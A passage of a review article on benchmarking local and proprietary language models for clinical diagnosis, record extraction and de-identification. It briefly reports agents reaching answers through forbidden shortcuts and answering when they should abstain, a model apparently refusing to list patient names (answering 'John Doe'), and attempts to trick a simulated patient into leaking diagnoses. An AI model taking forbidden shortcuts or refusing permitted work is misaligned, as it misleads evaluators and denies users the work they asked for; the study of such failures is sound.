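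A simulated consultation is not a valid test of diagnosis if the patient model reveals the diagnosis too early. Ferber and colleagues found that the patient model never did so in 933 consultations, or in 880 deliberate attempts to trick it into doing so. They also asked it reworded versions of 622 questions, and its answers agreed in 99.4% of cases.

MIRA reached the right diagnosis in 88.9% of 574 cases covering eight diseases. On a subset of 311 cases it scored 87.8%, while four board-certified physicians using the same interface scored 78.1%. A second group of six, mostly residents, scored 71.1%. This comparison does not show that MIRA is the better emergency physician. The physicians could not see or touch patients, and they ordered only 28% of the blood tests in the original records, compared with MIRA's 51%, so they often had less information. In a separate test of 80 cases, a modified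 MIRA admitted every patient who needed admission, but it also admitted 6 of the 20 people with pulmonary embolism who could have gone home.

### Local models against GPT-5.2

A Dresden group that includes some of MIRA's developers then tried the same task with models running on local hardware (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026, *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*). They dropped MIRA's 23 pancreatic cancer cases because that diagnosis depends heavily on images and their system reads only text. This left 551 cases of appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis, pancreatitis, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and urinary tract infection. Each model handled every case five times, with at most ten turns per consultation.

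| Model | Weights | Accuracy on 551 cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Proprietary | 90.7% |
| Qwen-3.5 | Open | 90.0% |
| GLM-5 | Open | 89.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Open | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss | Open | 85.3% |

Qwen-3.5, the best local model, scored 0.7 percentage points below GPT-5.2. If exactly one of the two was right in 10% of the cases, the data would be consistent with Qwen-3.5 being anywhere from about 2 points better to 3 points worse. This is good evidence that the two are about equally accurate on these seven conditions, and much stronger evidence than most of the comparisons on published cases provide. However, running Qwen-3.5 locally requires a server with several data-centre GPUs, because the version in this study has 397 billion parameters, which take up about 400 GB at 8 bits each. GPT-5.2 is also several releases behind what OpenAI now sells.

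The Dresden team ran two further tests on local models only, so the results show how well those models handle other cases but not how they compare with proprietary ones. On 2,400 cases of four abdominal conditions, also from MIMIC-IV, Qwen-3.5 scored 83.8% and GLM-4.5-Air 81.2%. The previous best open-weight result on that test was 70.5%, by Google's Gemma 3. In many of the remaining errors, the models confused conditions that look alike, such as appendicitis and diverticulitis.

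The other test, VivaBench, consists of 990 cases from published case reports in ten specialty groups. Qwen-3.5 scored 72.2% and gpt-oss 68.0%, even though the marking also accepted a reasonable alternative diagnosis. These cases are harder by design and a better guide to performance on a ward, where patients' conditions are not limited to seven. Because the cases were published, they may have been in the models' training data. MIMIC-IV is less likely to have been, since researchers must register to use it, but Ferber and colleagues do not rule it out.

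Another language model marked the diagnoses in the 551 cases, so the team asked physicians to check 181 of them. The physicians first made their own diagnosis from the same information, without seeing the recorded diagnosis or the tested model's. They then judged whether the recorded diagnosis and the tested model's were each clinically valid. They accepted both in 81.8% of cases and only the tested model's in 4.4%. The automatic marking of the tested model's diagnosis matched the physicians' judgement in 167 cases (92.3%). The sample was partly random, but the team added patients with the rarer conditions, including every remaining case of pneumonia, the condition on which all the models did worst.

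Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the labels. In one case, the model repeatedly diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of the fatty tags on the bowel, and the radiologist had made the same diagnosis. The hospital had recorded it as diverticulitis because the billing codes of the time had no entry for epiploic appendagitis. A score of 90% on such data probably understates the model's accuracy slightly, and the label errors also make small differences between models hard to interpret.

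### Models that fit on one card

Few hospitals have a server that can run a 397-billion-parameter model. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer et al., 2026) compared Google's smaller proprietary models with self-hosted open-weight models, including a 4-bit copy of Gemma 4 31B. In one test, the models received all the findings for patients with one of four abdominal conditions. The other test had 10,000 cases and 19 conditions, and the models had to request each finding by name.

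| Model | Weights | All findings supplied | Must request findings | Pancreatitis: all key types of blood test obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Proprietary | 88.7% | 87.9% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high reasoning | Proprietary | 88.6% | 84.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 86.7% | 83.7% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 90.4% | 83.6% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Open | 82.0% | 51.3% | 3.2% |

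Qwen3.6-35B was the best of these models at interpreting findings that somebody else had collected, but it scored more than 4 points below Gemini 3.5 Flash when it had to collect them itself. The two tests use different patients, so the drop within a row means little, but the change in ranking is informative. One possible reason for it is that Qwen ordered too few tests. It obtained at least one result each for inflammation, pancreatic enzymes and severity in about half of the pancreatitis cases (last column). This cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ordered even less and still scored slightly higher. All the models had a list of the 19 possible diagnoses, which made the task easier than a real consultation.

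Tests that supply the findings can hide how poorly a model runs a consultation. The 2B model scored a tolerable 82% when given the findings, but failed badly when it had to run the consultation itself. Almost a third of its requests there were repeats or went over the limit.

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a model nearly as small, Qwen3.5-4B, in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*. Running on a single-GPU Nvidia DGX Spark, it scored 84.0% on the 551 Dresden cases, six percentage points below a model with about a hundred times as many parameters. The comparison is rough, because this team changed the tools slightly, required the model to order at least two tests, and had the 4B model mark its own diagnoses. Marking by an outside model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, matched the 4B model's in 99.5% of cases.

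On 274 VivaBench cases across specialties, the small 4B model scored 48.2%, against 66.8% for a 27B model and 73.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's weights are open as well, so openness cannot explain its 25-point lead over the 4B model. The 4B model ran the consultation for one case of tuberculosis of the nervous system five times. In three runs it obtained a positive tuberculosis test on the spinal fluid but diagnosed Lyme disease, an autoimmune inflammation and a tapeworm infection, one in each run. In the other two it never ordered the test and diagnosed a stroke.

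### Whether more elaborate agents help

Adding software around a weak model, such as a planner, web search or a second model to criticise the first, has so far brought only small gains. Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, put Llama 4 inside an open-source agent system called OpenManus. On simulated consultations built from exam questions, Llama 4 alone scored 51.4%. The plain agent system scored 48.1%, and a version with medical instructions and encouragement to use its tools scored 60.3%. That gain was not statistically significant, and it took nearly twelve times as many tokens and twice as long.

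On knowledge questions, the system scored significantly higher than Llama 4 alone (30.3% against 23.2%) but used about a hundred times as many tokens. The Dresden team found that adding a critic did not improve accuracy. The doctor model scored 87.1% when it could consult Google's MedGemma before giving its final answer, compared with 88.4% without MedGemma.

Some models fail these tests for reasons unrelated to medicine. When MedGemma played the doctor in Liu and colleagues' study, it reached the limit of 20 exchanges in every consultation without giving a diagnosis. GPT-4.1 scored 1.4% on the consultations built from exam questions, although it did about as well as the best system on the knowledge questions. On a version with images, it gave no diagnosis in more than 93% of cases. The Dresden team rejected several open-weight candidates at the outset, some because they could not format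 a test order correctly. A hospital that wants an agent should first check that the model can format orders and give a diagnosis, since the check takes an afternoon and a high exam score does not guarantee either ability.

### Selective autonomy

Even 90% accuracy means one wrong diagnosis in ten. The Dresden team addresses this with selective autonomy, in which the system acts alone only on cases that pass a reliability test and refers the rest to a clinician. The test is based on the idea that a model is more likely to be right when it reaches the same diagnosis every time than when its diagnosis varies. The procedure has four steps.

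1. Run the whole consultation five times from the beginning. The models choose their words partly at random, so the questions, tests and diagnosis can differ between runs.
2. Convert each of the five final diagnoses into a list of numbers with a small language model that gives similar numbers to phrases of similar meaning.
3. Compare the diagnoses in all ten possible pairs and average the similarities. The result is close to 1 if all five runs agree.
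4. Accept the diagnosis if the average is at least 0.90. Otherwise refer the case.

Applied to GLM-4.5-Air's consultations, the rule gave these results:

| | Cases | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 272 | 269 | 3 | 98.9% |
| Referred | 279 | 230 | 49 | 82.4% |
| All | 551 | 499 | 52 | 90.6% |

The system accepted 49.4% of the cases and sent 49 of its 52 errors to a clinician. Nearly 18% of the referred diagnoses are wrong, about twice the overall rate. Most are still right, which makes the clinician's job harder in one respect, because a tired reader can easily start to approve diagnoses without checking them carefully. The study's headline accuracy of 90.04% is for Qwen-3.5, so it can't be combined with this system's 98.9% accuracy on accepted cases to calculate accuracy on the referred ones.

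The test produced only three errors, which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 4 to 32 wrong diagnoses per thousand accepted patients. Every patient in the test had one of seven conditions serious enough for hospital admission. Many emergency department patients have other conditions or nothing serious, and nobody has measured how well the rule works for them.

Running each case more times makes the rule stricter. The system accepted seven wrong diagnoses with three runs per case and only one with ten, while the share of accepted cases fell from 51.7% to 46.3%. Five runs use about five times as much computation as one. The same threshold can also give different results in different set-ups. At a threshold of 0.85, changing only the small model that compares the diagnoses raised the share of accepted cases from 62.6% to 73.9%, with no gain in accuracy. A hospital would therefore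 need to test the 0.90 threshold on its own system before relying on it.

Agreement between runs was better at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones than the other signals the team tried, which took less computation. In random pairs of one right and one wrong diagnosis, the right one had higher agreement 86% of the time, while the model assigned a higher probability to its words 75% of the time. In a stress test, the researchers removed the patient model's information, so that it made up its symptoms. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%, and agreement also fell sharply, but the word probabilities hardly changed, and for pneumonia they rose.

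Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree cannot catch an error it makes every time. On VivaBench, Qwen-3.5's best result was 89.9% accuracy on the 32% of cases it accepted, so about one accepted diagnosis in ten was wrong. Physicians reviewed ten of these errors. Some were defensible, such as diagnosing a heart attack in a patient whose later tests showed Takotsubo syndrome, a stress reaction that mimics one. In others, the model diagnosed a familiar disease despite the clue that ruled it out. In the MIMIC-IV tests, accuracy was also lower for older patients.

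Jakob Kather, the study's senior author, wants such systems to support physicians' decisions but never to take over completely, according to idw's *Dresdner Forschende entwickeln lokalen KI-Agenten zur verlässlichen Unterstützung medizinischer Entscheidungen* (2026). A rule that leaves half of the diagnoses unreviewed is hard to reconcile with that aim, and European data and device law would both treat unreviewed diagnoses far more strictly than advice. The same agreement score could just as well set the order in which a clinician reads the cases, without giving the system any autonomy.

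### Deciding when to refer everything

Qiu and colleagues looked for a signal that needs only one consultation. When the doctor model is ready to submit its diagnosis, their software hides the diagnosis and the reasoning, and shows a model only the evidence: history, examination, laboratory results and scan reports. It asks how far this evidence is enough for a diagnosis, on a five-level scale from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". The software doesn't wait for a written answer. It reads the probability the model gives to each level, corrects for the model's habit of favouring some levels even when the input is blank, and takes a weighted average:

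score = 0 × p₁ + 0.25 × p₂ + 0.5 × p₃ + 0.75 × p₄ + 1 × p₅

If the model assigns a probability of 60% to the top level, 30% to the next and 10% to the middle one, the score is 0.875. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number works less well, because it answered either 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of the cases, which makes it impossible to set a threshold in the middle.

Of the 551 cases, the model diagnosed 98.9% of the highest-scoring half correctly. Using agreement between five runs instead gave the same accuracy but took about five times the computation. Because the diagnosis is hidden during scoring, the score measures the quality of the evidence and can miss cases where the model misread it. One patient with gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder got a high score of 0.853, but the model had diagnosed simple biliary colic. It got the diagnosis right in four repeat runs, so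 comparing the runs could have exposed the error.

The team therefore combined the two methods in a protocol that a hospital runs before going live. The hospital takes 120 to 300 of its own past cases and sets the threshold so that the system accepts half of them. It then calculates a lower limit that the true accuracy on the accepted half should exceed with 95% confidence. If the limit is at least 95%, the hospital can use the single-run score. If not, it tries agreement between five runs, and if that fails too, a clinician reviews every case.

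This standard is hard to meet with a small sample. With 300 test cases and 150 accepted, the rule allows at most three errors. A target of 98% is practically impossible to meet, because a single error among the 150 reduces the lower limit to about 97%. When Qiu and colleagues tried that target on the 551 cases, the protocol referred every case in 85.5% of their simulated trials.

The single-run score passed with the 95% target in 98% of trials on the 551 cases. It usually failed on 599 of the abdominal cases, so the protocol moved to the five-run score, which nearly always passed. No score passed on VivaBench, even after the team lowered the target to 90%. The accepted half contained 55.5% correct diagnoses with the 4B model, 81.0% with the 27B model and 86.1% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A clinician would have to review every case with any of the three models.

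The last test used the records of 181 patients with liver cancer from the team's own hospital in Chengdu, and the 4B model named the type of cancer from the written record. With complete records, 98.9% of the accepted diagnoses were right. This is less impressive than it looks, because every accepted patient had the more common type and a simple search for cancer terms in the scan reports matched the model's overall accuracy. Accuracy among accepted cases fell to 94.5% without the radiologists' conclusions and to 84.6% without any scan reports. Repeating the run didn't help, because the model made the same mistakes each time. The protocol correctly referred everything in at least 98.5% of trials with the reduced records. It also referred everything in 72% of trials with the complete records, mainly because such a small sample leaves little room for error.

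For referred cases, Qiu and colleagues recommend hiding the model's diagnosis from the clinician by default, so that a probable error does not influence the review. They did not measure the clinicians' time, so it is unknown how much work the whole arrangement would save.

### Systems that answer when they should not

A reliability test matters more because models mostly don't hold back on their own when the evidence is thin. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems, some built from vendors' frontier models and some from open-weight models, on 750 audit tasks using MIMIC-IV records. One such task is deciding whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent must search the record, apply the relevant guideline and answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%, and every system erred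 more often by giving a definite answer when it should have abstained than by abstaining when it should have answered.

The agent also reached some correct answers through forbidden shortcuts. When the researchers excluded these answers, scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 points and the ranking changed. A hospital that picked its system by accuracy alone could end up with one that often takes such shortcuts to reach the right answer.

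The benchmark has two weaknesses as a comparison of open and proprietary models. First, the proprietary models ran in their vendors' own agent software, while the open-weight models all ran in one shared program, so any gap in scores reflects the software as well as the model. Second, the answer key comes mostly from votes on every case by three proprietary systems, built on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Clinicians decided only the 11 cases in which all three disagreed, though a clinical board also checked a sample. Models related to those three may answer similarly and score a few points higher as a result.

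### Hindsight in the patient's history

The simulated patient in MIRA answers from a discharge summary, and the patients in the tests that followed in effect do the same. A physician writes that summary after the diagnosis is known and records the symptoms that turned out to matter, so the simulated patient may give a clearer account than the real one did on arrival.

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, tried to measure the effect with emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV. They gave four language models different descriptions of the same patients and asked for the most likely of 50 diagnosis groups. The models got 25.4% right from the triage record and earlier medical history, 39.7% from the kind of summary that benchmark builders write, and 45.3% from the history in the discharge summary. Deleting disease names from all the texts did not change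 the gaps.

The gaps of 14 and 20 points are upper limits on the effect of hindsight, because a patient with intestinal bleeding may well have mentioned black stools on arrival, and MIMIC-IV has no physician's note from that moment to confirm this. The gaps also come from models that read a text once and could not order tests, so subtracting them from the Dresden scores would be wrong. Benchmark builders had worried more about software that invents results for tests the patient never had, sometimes with access to the true diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues found that giving such software the diagnosis barely changed how strongly its laboratory results pointed to the answer.

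Six interactive agents also scored higher with the benchmark-style texts, but their ranking barely changed. Hindsight therefore probably has little effect on the finding that Qwen-3.5 comes close to GPT-5.2, since it should help both models. The claim that a system can accept half its cases with 98.9% accuracy is more vulnerable to hindsight because it depends on absolute accuracy rather than a comparison. A hospital can run a fairer test than these researchers could, because its records contain timestamped notes that emergency physicians wrote when patients arrived. It can build its simulated patients from what was known at that time.

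## Accuracy on real hospital records

Most of the simulated patients came from one Boston hospital, whose records are in English. A hospital's own text is often harder to use. Clinicians write for colleagues who know the local shorthand, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. They misspell words, copy old passages into new notes and leave out results that colleagues can look up elsewhere. One patient's file can cover decades. In much of the world, it is not in English, the language developers mostly use to train and test their models.

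Real records also have no reference answers until clinicians write them, and clinicians make mistakes too. For *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, an oncologist answered questions about patients' files and then answered them again two months later, and only 87.4% of the answers matched.

Most studies of this kind report a score called F1, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of true items that the model finds, and precision is the share of its reported items that are true.

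F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a set of notes contains 100 names, and a model marks 80 words as names, 60 of them correctly. Its recall is 60%, its precision is 75% and its F1 is 0.67. A model cannot get a high F1 by marking everything, because its precision would be very low. But F1 weights missed items and false alarms equally, although they are rarely equally bad for a hospital. When there are several kinds of item, researchers often average the F1 scores of all the kinds ("macro F1"), so that a rare kind counts as much as a common one.

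### Seven tasks in Lausanne

The university hospital in Lausanne wanted to know what it could do without a modern server. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) describes tests of six open-weight models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, on the hospital's French records. The models ran on three older graphics cards and received instructions but no worked examples.

| Task | Test material | Best result |
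|---|---|---|
| Find a planted fact | 500 discharge letters | F1 of 0.998 |
| Detect identifying details | Letters, reports and other documents | F1 of 0.34, against 0.94 for a small fine-tuned model |
| Find side effects of cancer immunotherapy | 400 discharge letters | F1 of 0.35 |
| Translate letters into English | 20 letters | Clinicians satisfied with three models |
| Summarise letters for clinicians | 40 letters | Word-overlap score of 0.169 out of 1 |
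| Rewrite letters for patients | 14 letters | Clinicians dissatisfied with readability, very dissatisfied with tone |
| Suggest diagnoses and treatments | 10 neurology cases | Ratings mostly from dissatisfied to neutral |

For the first task, the researchers put two sentences in different parts of a long French letter, one naming a dinosaur Jackson and the other stating that Jackson is purple. They then asked what colour the dinosaur was. Llama 3.1 8B almost always answered correctly, so a small model can connect two distant sentences in such a letter. Finding a clinical fact is harder because a discharge letter contains many similar facts, while the sentences about the dinosaur stand out.

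The gap between 0.34 and 0.94 for identifying details is somewhat exaggerated because the two figures seem to use different kinds of average. A plain average over the seven listed kinds of detail gives about 0.39 for the best language models and 0.90 for the fine-tuned model, an older and much smaller type that the hospital had trained on about 3,000 of its own documents. Five of the six language models scored zero on names. One of them answered "John Doe" for every document, which the researchers tentatively attribute to its safety training. Falcon3 scored 0.90 on dates and zero on names, so it may have refused to list names it could recognise.

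Identifying side effects was a fairer test of clinical reading, because a model has to find a mention of an inflamed bowel or thyroid in the letter and probably also judge whether the cancer drug caused it. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did best overall, but no model scored above 0.11 on neurological side effects.

The evidence on summaries is weaker. The score counts strings of words that a summary shares with a reference text, so a correct summary in different words scores badly. No clinician read these summaries. The translation test shows that automatic scores can mislead. Phi-4 came first on automatic measures of similarity, but clinicians rated it only about neutral and preferred Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small. They found no invented content in Mistral Small's 20 translations, but found some in 11 of the 20 by Meditron3-Phi4, a version of Phi-4 with extra medical training.

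Three clinicians rated the diagnoses and treatments, and no model reached "satisfied" on any criterion. Ten cases are too few to rank the six models, but enough to show that a hospital should not rely on them for neurology advice.

The Lausanne study measures how well a hospital would do if it downloaded a small model and gave it instructions without fine-tuning it for the task. All six models tested date from early 2025 or before, and none has more than 24 billion parameters. The study included no proprietary model, so it cannot show that local models are worse than proprietary ones.

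### Finding what the record states

The Finnish researchers had two 80 GB cards, so they could test models of up to 70 billion parameters. They used 1,664 questions about 183 patients who had been screened or treated for breast cancer. Each model read the patient's whole extract and answered questions such as which breast had the tumour. A simple program that searched for matching words got 45.4% right.

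| Model | Accuracy at 16 bits | Accuracy at 4 bits | Peak memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.3% | 92.1% | 54 GB |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.1% | 94.1% | 21 GB |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.7% | 92.5% | 36 GB |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.1% | 85.3% | 10 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 72.6% | 13 GB |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 66.9% | 12 GB |

A small local model can therefore look up a stated fact. Qwen3-30B at 4 bits fits on a single 24 GB graphics card and was about as accurate as a model more than twice its size. The newer Qwen3-4B beat Llama 3.1 8B by 11 points, so Lausanne might have got better results on some tasks by waiting a few months for newer models.

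Two models did much worse when compressed to 8 bits than to 4. At 8 bits, Llama 3.1 70B fell to 65.1%, and a DeepSeek model of the same size fell from 94.8% to 11.2%. Eight bits preserve more of a model than four, so a hospital that chose 8 bits to be cautious would have installed a broken system. For the same reason, rounding alone cannot explain the drops, and a software fault seems more likely.

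An oncologist reviewed the 78 answers by Llama 3.1 70B that the automatic marking had counted as wrong. Of these, 48 were clinically significant errors, or 2.9% of all the model's answers. For 16 questions, the model answered one phrasing correctly but made a clinically significant error on another with the same meaning. The hardest question was whether the patient had received drug treatment before surgery, which requires putting events in order. Accuracy on this question ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% across models.

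These results probably overstate the models' accuracy. The prompt listed the possible answers, and the researchers dropped every question that the oncologist had answered differently the second time. The authority that supplied the data had also cut the files down to material relevant to breast cancer, so the longest had about 5,500 words. Accuracy usually fell a little as files got longer. For Qwen3-30B, it fell from 96.3% on the shortest quarter of files to 94.7% on the longest.

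Finnish itself caused less trouble than one might expect. Two models with extra training in Finnish did no better than general ones, and they were seriously limited by being able to read only about 8,000 tokens. On the longest quarter of the files, the larger one got 6.2% right. A hospital that works in a smaller language should check a specialised model's input limit before its vocabulary. However, none of the studies in this section gave a model the same records in two languages, so none measured how much the language alone reduces accuracy.

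Small models are less dependable when they have to cite their evidence. Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, describe their entry in a competition on answering patients' questions about their own records. On 20 development cases, proprietary models typically scored above 0.50 F1 at picking the sentences that support an answer. Open-weight models scored well below that and depended heavily on the prompt, and the marking software could not read some of their output. Google's MedGemma 27B came close to the proprietary models on other parts of the task. Twenty cases is a very small sample, but the weakness matters because a physician checks an answer by reading the passage it cites.

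### When size or fine-tuning makes the difference

Clinical notes often imply a diagnosis without naming it, for example by listing a drug or an abnormal result. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, asked 46 models whether each of 29 conditions was present in 380 American notes. The study can separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of having open weights, because 42 of the models were open-weight and ranged from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters.

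| Model | Weights | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 75.6% | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Proprietary | 66.7% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 75.8% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 64.4% | 78.5% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 75.9% | 54.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Open | 89.5% | 20.1% | 32.8% |

Open-weight models of about 70 billion parameters matched the proprietary models of their time, but the small ones did not. Size mostly improved precision. Llama 3.1 8B found as many of the true conditions as Llama 3.3 70B, but it also reported many more conditions that the patients did not have. Although Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o had similar F1 scores, Llama would suit a search for possible trial participants, whom a nurse then checks, while GPT-4o would suit a list that nobody checks.

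Even the best scores are modest, perhaps partly because of how the notes were labelled. One medical student labelled one hospital's notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled the other's, with a senior radiologist making spot checks. The proprietary models are also old, so the parity may not extend to current ones. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) also found an advantage for the larger model, with Llama 3.1 70B doing better than the 8B version on most of the items extracted.

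On a narrow task, a small fine-tuned model can match a larger one. Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, trained Gemma 3 12B to read head-CT reports and classify bleeding in the skull as acute, subacute, chronic or mixed. Before fine-tuning, the model had a macro F1 of 0.667 on 100 test reports. Training on 2,000 real reports raised this to 0.845, close to GPT-4o's 0.850, and the model can run on a single 24 GB graphics card. Training on 2,000 reports that GPT-4o had invented did not improve the score (0.645).

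GPT-4o had also labelled the real reports, so the small model learned to reproduce its labels, including the mistakes. Both models did badly on chronic bleeding, scoring 0.46 and 0.48, because they confused it with old strokes and the after-effects of surgery. The test set contained only six chronic and five subacute cases, yet those two classes make up half of the macro F1. A hospital that copies the method must also get labels for its own reports, either by sending de-identified reports to a hosted model once, as Mansuri and colleagues did, or by paying clinicians to label them.

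Fine-tuning can also ruin a model. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) adapted small models using 200 annotated dental notes, full of abbreviations and tooth numbers, and tested them on 1,000 other notes. Qwen2.5-14B started with an F1 of 0.780. A first round of training lowered this to 0.730 by making the model report too much, and a second round, which contrasted its errors with the right answers, raised it to 0.864. The same two rounds took Google's gemma-2-9b from 0.624 to 0.020, because it ended up reporting almost nothing. A trial on the 200 training notes predicted which models would do well on these notes much better than public leaderboards, which predicted it only loosely.

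### Removing identifying details

To meet a legal standard of de-identification, a hospital needs software that misses almost no identifiers, so recall matters more here than F1. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed 96.0% of the 5,322 identifiers annotators had marked, while TiDE, a purpose-built system from Stanford, removed 75.9%. The language models' lead was much smaller on a second set of notes from the same hospital, which had more conventional identifiers.

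At 96% recall, 211 identifiers remained in 100 notes, or about two per note. The open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 removed 98.3% but also made more than 2,000 needless redactions. With the basic prompt, only a fifth of gpt-oss-120b's redactions were correct. Adding examples of what not to redact raised that to 92%. The smaller gpt-oss-20b often cut the note short and did worse than TiDE. The other four open-weight models in the test have at least 229 billion parameters, so this study is of little use to a hospital with one graphics card.

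Local shorthand caused 61 of Claude's 211 misses. When the researchers told it to look for hospital abbreviations, building names and pager numbers, those misses fell to 13. They had written these instructions after studying errors in the same notes, so another hospital should expect a smaller gain from writing its own.

The annotators had missed local shorthand too. The models redacted 414 items that were not in the answer key. An expert checked 49 of them and found that all were real identifiers. The researchers then corrected the key for the ten notes with the most disagreement. On those notes, Claude's recall with the basic prompt dropped from 97.2% to 84.7%, although its output had not changed. Published recall figures may therefore be too high wherever annotators and models overlook the same abbreviations.

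Using a proprietary model to remove identifiers is somewhat circular, because the hospital must first send it the identifiable note. Palacios and colleagues did so under a business associate agreement with Amazon that ruled out retaining the data or training on it. A hospital without such an agreement needs a local tool. Palacios and colleagues cite an earlier test in which local language models removed about 99.2% of identifiers from 250 clinical letters in another language, so local tools can work well on some kinds of text.

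The other local option is a small model trained on the hospital's own notes, as in Lausanne, but it may not work elsewhere. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found 39% of the names in a different collection of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. Results on synthetic notes may also not hold for real records. In *Guardians of the data*, a study of Brazilian Portuguese, a small fine-tuned model was best on synthetic text, but GPT-4o was best on real records.

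Larger models are also better at de-identification. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* compares nine systems on 3,650 British records. Microsoft's de-identification service came close to clinicians' performance, while the smaller language models often removed too much or invented text. Place names remain hard for every kind of model. In *SHIELD* (2026), none of the four models tested (two Gemini and two open-weight) found more than 66% of them. Automatic de-identification therefore reduces exposure but does not eliminate it, and a hospital should have a person read any text where an error would be unacceptable.

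### Advice on real outpatients

The Mainz group behind the tumour-board test also tested three small models on an ordinary laptop. In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, Buhr, Seifen and colleagues (2025) removed the diagnosis and treatment from the German notes of 30 ear, nose and throat outpatients and asked the models to supply them. Three consultants marked the advice as hazardous in 54% of their ratings for Llama 3 8B, 47% for Gemma 2 9B and 32% for Mistral Nemo, compared with 1% for the treating doctors.

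Some of the advice was dangerous. For a three-year-old girl with fluid behind her eardrums and suspected enlarged adenoids, the doctor recommended removing the adenoids and inserting drains. Llama 3 recommended speech therapy and taking out her tonsils, and Gemma 2 recommended surgery to repair the eardrum. In another case, both models added antibiotics for a patient with chronic sinusitis who was nearly free of symptoms.

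The comparison somewhat favours the doctors, because they had seen the patients and may have known things they did not write down. The consultants worked in the same department and recognised the models' answers at least 97% of the time, so the rating was not really blind. The notes contained misspellings, and some answers were in English although the instructions were in German. These limitations would not explain the wrong operation for a child.

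The group also gave ten simulated cases to the same models and to GPT-4o. The consultants marked one of GPT-4o's 30 ratings as hazardous (3%), compared with 23% for both Gemma 2 and Mistral Nemo and 53% for Llama 3. These results suggest that a stronger model would give much safer advice, but they are weak evidence of how GPT-4o would do on the real notes. The simulated cases may have been easier, since Gemma 2's hazard rate on them was half its rate on real patients. The local models here are also from 2024, and newer ones on a similar notebook did better with the tumour board's patients, but a hazard rate of 17% is still far too high for a clinician in a hurry.

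### Errors that both kinds of model missed

Hospitals would also like a model to proofread reports before anyone acts on them. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) translated 256 radiology reports from German into English and made four copies of each, adding a different kind of error to each copy. They asked both models whether each report contained an error.

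| Planted error | Example | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | Lesion moved from the right to the left side of the brain | 68% | 52% |
| Impossible finding | "Metal" calcifications in the brain | 41% | 31% |
| Contradiction | Stable cancer described as progressing | 79% | 67% |
| Unsuitable recommendation | Urgent CT scan after a normal chest X-ray | 78% | 66% |
| All errors | | 66.5% | 54.0% |

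GPT-4.1 was clearly better, but it still missed a third of serious errors, too many for it to serve as a safeguard. Both models found contradictions and odd recommendations more easily than impossible findings, which a trainee radiologist would probably notice at once. The study used one simple prompt and two models that do not reason at length before answering, which is limited evidence for the researchers' conclusion that current language models have a basic gap in medical reasoning. It also did not test whether radiologists would have found the same errors under the same conditions.

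A bigger problem is that all 1,024 reports contained an error. A program that answered "error" every time would have scored 100%, so the detection rates cannot show whether either model would be usable on a ward where most reports are correct. When the models also had to name the kind of error, GPT-4.1 was right in 48.2% of reports and Llama in 36.0%. Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues have published the altered reports, and a hospital could use them to test a newer model. The hospital should add many correct reports from its own archive and count the false alarms.

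## What hospitals using these models have observed

Tests on stored records measure how often a model is right, but not whether clinicians will use it, act on its answers or treat patients better as a result. A hospital can learn that only by using the model in daily work. Hospitals have now done this with both local and proprietary models, but only a few have measured more than how much their staff used them.

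### Qwen3 inside the record system in Brussels

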